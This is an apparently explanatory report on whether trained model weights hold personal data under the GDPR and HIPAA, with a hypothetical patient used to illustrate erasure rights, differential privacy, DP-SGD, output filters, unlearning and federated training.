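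The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's works. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a court could accept both findings and conclude that some models contain some works. The Board takes the same case-by-case approach to whether models contain personal data.

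The Munich ruling supports the third premise, because the court accepted that billions of parameters can embody a text even though nobody can read it in them directly. It gives less support to the first, because the lyrics of a hit song appear on many web pages, so a model is far more likely to memorise them than a discharge note posted on one family blog.

The legal tests also differ, because copyright protects wording while data protection law covers the information however someone phrases it. If a model outputs that Mrs Harlow "lives on Mill Lane, at number 12", it reveals her address without reproducing anyone's text. A model could therefore contain personal data without infringing copyright.

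English copyright law covers the weights only if someone imports or distributes them in the UK, so the web version of Stable Diffusion, which runs on servers abroad, would presumably fall outside it even if Getty won (Taylor Wessing (2026)). The GDPR applies to a company that offers its chatbot to people in the EU, even if the servers are elsewhere. Getty's appeal may not help either side of the data protection dispute. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, and if the court agrees, it won't have to decide what the weights contain.

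The Munich court also mentioned a Hungarian case before the Court of Justice, C-250/25, that should clarify the EU rules (European Audiovisual Observatory). In what appears to be the same case, an adviser to the Court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). Liability for answers is compatible with every position on the weights, including Hamburg's.

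### Weights under HIPAA

HIPAA's definition of PHI covers identifiable health information in any form, so its wording does not exclude model weights. When HHS proposed stricter security rules for electronic PHI in January 2025, it said that the HIPAA rules protect electronic PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a covered entity or business associate maintains for its regulated functions. This commentary on the proposal is not binding, and HHS did not specify when a prediction model contains PHI, but the commentary implies that one can.

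The US hospital should therefore ask whether there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use the weights to identify a patient. For a large language model fine-tuned on a few thousand original notes, there probably is. The safe harbour is hard to apply because nobody can find and remove eighteen kinds of identifier from billions of numbers. An expert could test how easily names and dates can be extracted from the model and decide whether the risk is very small. It is simplest to de-identify the notes before training, since the model can't memorise identifiers that have been removed, though it can still memorise any that the software missed.

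Whether weights count as PHI matters most when a contractor does the training. A business associate's contract must require it to return or destroy all PHI when the work ends, if that is feasible. If the weights contain PHI, a software firm that trained a model on a hospital's notes can't simply keep the model for other customers. If the firm publishes those weights by mistake, it has disclosed PHI unlawfully, but HIPAA does not bind the strangers who download them.

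California has gone further than HHS, with a statute under which personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it.

### Access, correction and erasure

The Hamburg Commissioner considers that a person's data protection rights do not apply to the model itself. In the Commissioner's example, someone who types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets false information can ask the company for access, correction and, where it applies, erasure, at least for the input and output. The Commissioner's view is that the company has no duties under data protection law for storing the model on its servers, but the paper still advises the company to add filters against data extraction.

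If the weights are personal data, the same person can ask what the model holds about them. KC and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully exercise these rights over information that has no separate record in the model. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a developer could search for the information with structured prompts, or let the person propose some. The reply should explain that a complete search is impossible and that the model may invent answers. For Mrs Harlow, the EU hospital might try her name and record number in several phrasings, and it would also have to say how many times it tried.

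Correction is harder. After Nolte and colleagues edited the president's surname in GPT-J, the model gave the new surname for the original prompt but the old one when they reworded the question. A hospital that corrected Mrs Harlow's age this way could not be sure that the wrong age was gone.

Erasing Mrs Harlow's data could mean retraining the model without her note. Nolte and colleagues write that the energy alone can cost several million dollars for a large language model, and they consider the cheaper techniques for removing data not yet ready. They accept that some providers may be able to filter the output instead. For a hosted chatbot, the practical result is close to that of the Hamburg authority's view, since under either view the company blocks the sentence about Mrs Harlow and leaves the weights unchanged.

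The two views lead to different results for published weights. A filter on the developer's server has no effect on the 10,000 copies other people have downloaded. If the weights are personal data, the developer must tell each recipient about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that doesn't know who the recipients are can do little more than post a notice.

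Nolte and colleagues argue that these difficulties don't prevent weights from being personal data, because practical problems don't decide whether a law applies. The Court of Justice reasoned the same way in *Nowak*. Difficulty can still reasonably affect what a developer must do. For example, an order to retrain a model because of one memorised postcode would be disproportionate, but an order to filter out the postcode would not.

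### Using someone else's model

If model weights are personal data, Nolte and colleagues argue, then downloading, storing, fine-tuning and sharing them are all processing, and each needs a legal basis. This would apply to a travel company that downloads an open model to answer customers' questions, and to a university group that uploads its model to a public site such as Hugging Face. The most serious breaches of the GDPR carry fines of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Someone who runs the model at home for purely personal use is exempt.

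The travel company may also ask what happens if the developer had no legal basis for training. Hamburg's answer is that the violation belongs to the developer alone and does not affect anyone who uses the model. The Board's Opinion divides the question into three scenarios:

1. **The developer keeps using a model that retains personal data.** Authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for that use, the unlawful start counts against it.
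2. **Another company deploys such a model.** The company must have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from, and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check.
3. **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it.** The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect its later use. If the model then handles customers' messages, the GDPR applies to those messages in the ordinary way.

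For its check in the second scenario, the travel company doesn't have to audit ten billion web pages, but it can't ignore a published decision against the developer. Providers of high-risk AI systems must declare that their products comply with EU data protection law, and the Board lets authorities take such a declaration into account without treating it as proof.

In the third scenario, a developer could collect data unlawfully, train on it and end up with a model that anyone may use. The Board's safeguard against rewarding such violations is that authorities can still act against the training itself. They can fine the developer, order it to delete some or all of the training data or, if proportionate, order it to delete the model. They should consider whether retraining would be enough, how serious the violation was and what the remedy would cost.

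National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in violation of the rules, so an Italian court might disagree with the Board about a model that still contains such data.

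## What the definitions require of technical safeguards

A developer can clean its data before training, change how it trains, or restrict what people can get out of the finished model. These measures can help with compliance even when the model still contains personal data. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB accepted that making people harder to identify can help a developer show that its processing is necessary for a legitimate interest. But no technical measure provides a legal basis for the training, and most help with only part of a legal test.

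### Cleaning the notes

Removing the listed identifiers is most of what HIPAA's safe harbour requires. Under the GDPR, removing them usually only pseudonymises the data, because details such as Mrs Harlow's diagnosis and the remark about the mayor can still be used to identify her.

Detection software misses some identifiers, so some hospitals replace the ones it finds with realistic fake ones instead of blanks. For example, "Edith Harlow" might become "Joan Pritchard". Readers then can't easily tell which surnames are real ones the software missed. An expert assessing re-identification risk under HIPAA can take this into account, but a note that contains a real surname still fails the safe harbour. A model trained on the notes may also memorise that Joan Pritchard has Erdheim–Chester disease, and a real person may have that name.

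Removing duplicates makes extraction less likely, which matters for the Board's test of whether a model is anonymous. It helps little when a hospital fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand notes, because each pass through the data repeats every note. In the Yale experiment, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on one record. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates this with a survey about illegal drugs. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

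A drug user therefore says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so a "yes" does not prove that the person uses drugs. The survey can still estimate how common drug use is. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the 500 or so people who answered at random. The other 150 came from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so roughly 30% use drugs.

In general, a randomised procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible results,

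$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

For a private model, $A$ is the whole training run and the result is the weights. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means one record can change the probabilities less. In the survey, the largest ratio is 75/25 = 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, about 1.1. Because $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee is called *pure*.

The term $\delta$ allows a small probability of a worse leak, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records in the dataset. A procedure that published each note in full with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with $\delta = 0.00001$, but it would publish two notes on average from a dataset of 200,000.

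### What an attacker can learn

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a probability $p$ that Mrs Harlow's record was in the training set, and then studies the weights. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. With a pure guarantee that ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the attacker's new estimate is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} p}{e^{\varepsilon} p + 1 - p}.$$

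For an attacker who starts at 50%, this is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, even the best possible attack leaves real doubt about whether a person's record was in the training data, while an $\varepsilon$ of 8 guarantees almost no protection. Real attacks usually do much worse than these limits allow. A model trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 may therefore be hard to attack in practice, but the evidence for that comes from failed attacks, not from the guarantee.

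Budgets add up. If a hospital trains a new model every quarter on the same patients, each with an $\varepsilon$ of 2, simple addition gives 8 after a year. (More careful accounting gives a somewhat lower total.)

### How private training works

The usual method, known as DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in four ways:

1. **Sample.** The software includes each example in a batch at random, with a fixed probability.
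2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient for each example, which is the list of changes to the weights that would lower the loss on that example. If the gradient $g_i$ is longer than a limit $C$, the software shrinks it to length $C$.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every weight's total, and divides by the batch size $B$.
4. **Count the budget.** Accounting software works out the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that all the steps have used between them.

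The update to the weights is then

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \text{clip}(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Clipping is necessary because nobody knows in advance how strongly an unusual note might pull on the weights. Once every note's pull is at most $C$, the developer knows how much noise will hide it.

Google's largest published example is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, described in *VaultGemma* (2025). Google trained it on 13 trillion tokens with an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about 1 in 9 billion. The tokens were cut into passages of 1,024, with about 518,000 passages in an average batch. Any one passage had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch, and this uncertainty provides much of the privacy protection. The large batch also makes the noise weaker relative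 to the data. In a batch of 500, the same noise would be about a thousand times stronger by that measure.

### Protecting a passage and protecting a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the blog post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one passage, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. If the blog post with Mrs Harlow's note went in seven times, the general rule for groups of records gives an $\varepsilon$ of 7 × 2 = 14 for the post as a whole. The $\delta$ grows even faster and exceeds 1 from thirteen passages on, where the rule no longer gives any guarantee.

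The same problem arises in hospitals, where protecting each note with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 gives a patient with twenty notes an $\varepsilon$ of 20. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, the alternative is to sample whole users with all their data, which needs more sophisticated accounting. A hospital can do this more easily than a web scraper, because it can use record numbers to match notes to patients. It would clip each patient's combined contribution, so that a patient with twenty notes could influence the weights no more than a patient with one. Because there are fewer patients than notes, providing the same $\varepsilon$ per patient would reduce accuracy more than providing it per note.

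Even this does not protect everything about a person. Mr Harlow's file mentions his wife's illness, and under a guarantee that groups data by record number, that remark is part of his data rather than hers.

### Differential privacy and the Board's comparison

The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation compare what an observer can infer from a release with and without one person's data. Differential privacy makes nearly the same comparison. Both allow conclusions about people in general. If a model learns from other patients that Erdheim–Chester disease often affects the bones, someone who knows that Mrs Harlow has the disease may infer that she has bone pain, but they could do so even if the model had not been trained on her record.

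Differential privacy must hold for every possible dataset and for an attacker who already knows every other record, whereas the Board considers the actual data and what realistic observers know. The Board's comparison also removes everything that relates to the person, including the remark in Mr Harlow's file, while differential privacy removes whatever unit the developer chose.

A small $\varepsilon$ that covers all of a person's records is therefore very good evidence that a model passes the No Inference criterion, at least for what those records show. A large $\varepsilon$ is weak evidence either way. For example, the readmissions formula with thirty weights was fitted without noise and so has no finite $\varepsilon$, but it reveals almost nothing about any patient.

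For the same reason, a regulator could not settle the matter by setting a maximum. With a limit of 2, it would approve a model that protects individual passages but leaves a person with fifty passages exposed, and it would reject the harmless formula. The Board's 2024 opinion gives differential privacy as an example of an effective technique but does not treat its presence or absence as conclusive.

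The US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) as advice, not as a legal standard. The guidelines set out several factors to consider together and list common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. When NIST announced them, it gave the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible, a promise that the definition of differential privacy does not support.

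### What private training costs

Training VaultGemma took 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, and the developers found that a private model should be much smaller, and its batches much larger, than they would otherwise choose. The result performs about as well as ordinary models of five years earlier. These are its scores, in per cent, on three standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3, not private (1 billion) | GPT-2, from 2019 (1.5 billion) |
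|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In return, Google detected no memorisation in the model. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, and the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of these continuations.

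Using private training only to fine-tune an ordinary model takes less compute. This protects the hospital's notes but not the data the original model was trained on. If the original model memorised the daughter's blog post, private fine-tuning will not remove it.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested this approach on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were too recent to be in its original training data. They then prompted it to write those 355 articles from their titles and checked its claims with software. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an $\varepsilon$ of 16, and 31.6% with an $\varepsilon$ of 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning with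 an $\varepsilon$ of 8, which guarantees very little privacy, added no measurable knowledge of these topics. The gap was smaller for science topics, and private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge.

In a separate test, a smaller model was trained on invented facts. With an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The test used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other models.

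A privacy guarantee that protects each patient prevents a model from learning much about Erdheim–Chester disease from any one patient. A hospital can partly avoid this problem by starting from a model already trained on the medical literature. False statements are a harder problem, because the privately trained models produced them in place of facts they had failed to learn, and a false statement about a named patient can be personal data.

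The theoretical paper *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone might use a differential privacy guarantee to justify deploying a model without further review. A hospital's review would have to cover accuracy as well as privacy.

### Output filters and access limits

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks or rewrites anything that looks like personal data. The filter makes users less likely to obtain Mrs Harlow's address by asking for it, but it doesn't stop someone who has a copy of the weights from extracting it.

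Filters also miss personal data that is reworded or translated. One that blocks "12 Mill Lane" may let through "number twelve, on the lane by the mill" or the same address in French. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, favours general rules that stop a model from producing personal data over blacklists of particular people, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Another drawback of a blacklist is that the company has to keep a list of the people who asked it to delete their data.

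*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues for focusing privacy protection on a model's outputs. Private training defends against an attacker who has the weights, but most deployed models expose only their answers, so developers lose accuracy to guard against an attack that few people can attempt. This argument is reasonable for a model that stays on a hospital's own server. It does not hold for published weights, and the Board also expects developers to consider theft and accidental disclosure.

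Limits on access narrow the group of people whose abilities an organisation must consider. Under the Board's draft, if the data is properly secured, only authorised users can realistically obtain it. But access controls and contracts are not enough by themselves, and the organisation must still examine what authorised users could do. A cap on queries also gives only limited protection, because many users with a few attempts each can together draw out a rare answer.

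The Board also recommends a safety margin, because a leak elsewhere may give someone the information they lack. If someone steals the hospital's weights, the hospital has to reassess whether they are anonymous and may have to notify the authority and the patients.

### Unlearning and erasure requests

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain training data. The reliable way is to retrain from scratch without that data. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights, for example by training on the unwanted text with random labels, deleting the weights most involved with it, or training further on the remaining data.

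In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (2026), Ribero and two co-authors tested several approximate unlearning methods at Google. None met the strict standard, under which nobody can distinguish the model's outputs from those of a model retrained without the data. That standard is flawed, because properly retrained models also failed it when their batch sizes differed. The researchers therefore also tested whether the altered model was closer to a retrained model or to the original. Only the random-label method passed this second test, while further training, deleting weights and Selective Synaptic Dampening failed.

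They used simplified versions of each method, and Nachez notes in *Machine unlearning* that they have not yet validated the test on large language models. Researchers have found that information about supposedly forgotten text often remains readable in a language model's internal calculations after it has disappeared from the model's answers. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) describes the evaluation of unlearning as an open question and finds pitfalls in the common practice of testing it by membership inference.

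However, an erasure request legally depends on whether anyone could realistically still get information about Mrs Harlow out of the weights, and neither of Ribero's tests settles that. A model may differ detectably from a retrained one without revealing anything about her, in which case it holds no personal data about her. It may also be closer to the retrained model than to the original and still complete her address. Unlearning could satisfy her request if the hospital tests thoroughly for whether her information can still be extracted, but it would be unwise to assume that current methods remove it.

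A filter erases nothing, so it can satisfy an erasure request only if the authority accepts it as a substitute. According to the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, people can exercise their rights over a model as well as its training set unless the model is anonymous. PPC Land reports that the CNIL's usual solution is retraining, which a developer can do periodically to handle many requests at once, but that the CNIL accepts robust filters where retraining is disproportionate. The developer must then supply updated versions to its users, and can require them by contract to use only those.

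CNIL's *AI and GDPR* adds that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request altogether. A developer also doesn't have to keep training data just to answer later requests, at least if it can't identify the people in the data (CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*).

The EU hospital could realistically retrain its model without Mrs Harlow's notes and the remark in her husband's file, because fine-tuning on a few thousand notes takes hours or days. Its argument for using a filter instead would therefore be weak. A company that spent millions training a general model has a much better argument. If the hospital uses differential privacy, though, each retraining adds to the privacy loss of every patient who stays in the data.

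Nor would a filter meet a contractor's duty under HIPAA to return or destroy PHI, if the weights contain any.

### Federated training and attack tests

In *federated training*, several hospitals train one model without pooling their notes. A coordinator sends each hospital the current weights, each hospital trains on its own notes and returns only the changes to the weights, and the coordinator averages those changes. This avoids disclosing the notes themselves, so it helps with HIPAA's limits on disclosure and with the GDPR's requirement to use no more data than necessary.

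Federated training does not remove the need for a legal basis, because each hospital is still processing its patients' data. The weight updates that hospitals send to the coordinator are computed from patient notes and can reveal parts of them, so they may be personal data or PHI in the coordinator's hands. The final model can memorise a note as easily as if one hospital had trained it. Hospitals can reduce these risks by combining federated training with differential privacy and with encryption that lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates.

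Attack tests provide evidence about a model without changing it. They can also check an implementation of differential privacy, since a programming error can invalidate the guarantee. An auditor runs the procedure many times on two datasets that differ in one record and tests whether the output distributions differ by more than $\varepsilon$ allows. Ribero reports catching one faulty procedure with a few thousand samples, where an earlier tool needed millions. Such testing is practical for simple statistics but hardly for large models, because each sample would require a complete training run.

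| Safeguard | HIPAA de-identification | Whether weights are anonymous under the GDPR | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or replacing identifiers | Can meet the safe harbour | Reduces what the model can memorise | Rare diagnoses and other quasi-identifiers |
| Removing duplicates | Evidence for an expert | Makes extraction less likely | Near-copies, repeated passes, notes that occur once |
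| Differentially private training | Evidence for an expert | Strong evidence if $\varepsilon$ is small for each person | The original notes, and false statements |
| Output filter | Evidence only if recipients never get the weights | Reduces leaks through queries | Everything in the weights |
| Access limits | Narrow the anticipated recipients | Narrow whose means count | What authorised users can do |
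| Unlearning | Unproven as a way to destroy PHI | Evidence only if tests show the details are gone | Traces that the tests miss |
| Federated training | Avoids disclosing the notes | Little effect | Data in the updates and the final model |
| Attack testing | Results for an expert to assess | Evidence about the attacks tried | Other attacks |

### Documents for a model trained on discharge notes

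Suppose the EU hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 notes like Mrs Harlow's and claims that the weights are anonymous. The authority will start from the hospital's file on the model. Besides the risk assessments and test reports that the 2024 opinion lists, the file should cover:

- the legal basis and Article 9 exception for using the notes, and for any step that anonymises them
- the attackers the hospital considered, such as a curious employee, a thief with a copy of the weights, or a neighbour who knows the diagnosis
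- what the hospital did to each source of data, including measures that an outside supplier had already taken
- for private training, the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the unit they protect, and how many earlier models used the same patients
- how many attempts each attack test made, and its results for patients with rare diseases
- what the hospital told anyone who received the model about the remaining risks

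The hospital should keep this file after anonymising the data. It must explain in its privacy notice that it uses patients' data to produce anonymous data, and must not call the result "anonymous" or "de-identified" there if patients are still identifiable.

The HIPAA expert's report for the US hospital can be narrower, because it doesn't need to cover a legal basis or an impact assessment. For a model, a sound report would identify the anticipated recipients, whether they get the weights or only the answers, and what other information they could reasonably obtain. It would then give the extraction results and explain why the remaining risk is very small. It should also cover Mrs Harlow separately, because an average over 10,000 notes could hide the fact that the model completes hers.

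The expert should also say which changes would require a new analysis. An analysis based on hospital staff querying the model on a secure server does not cover publishing its weights.
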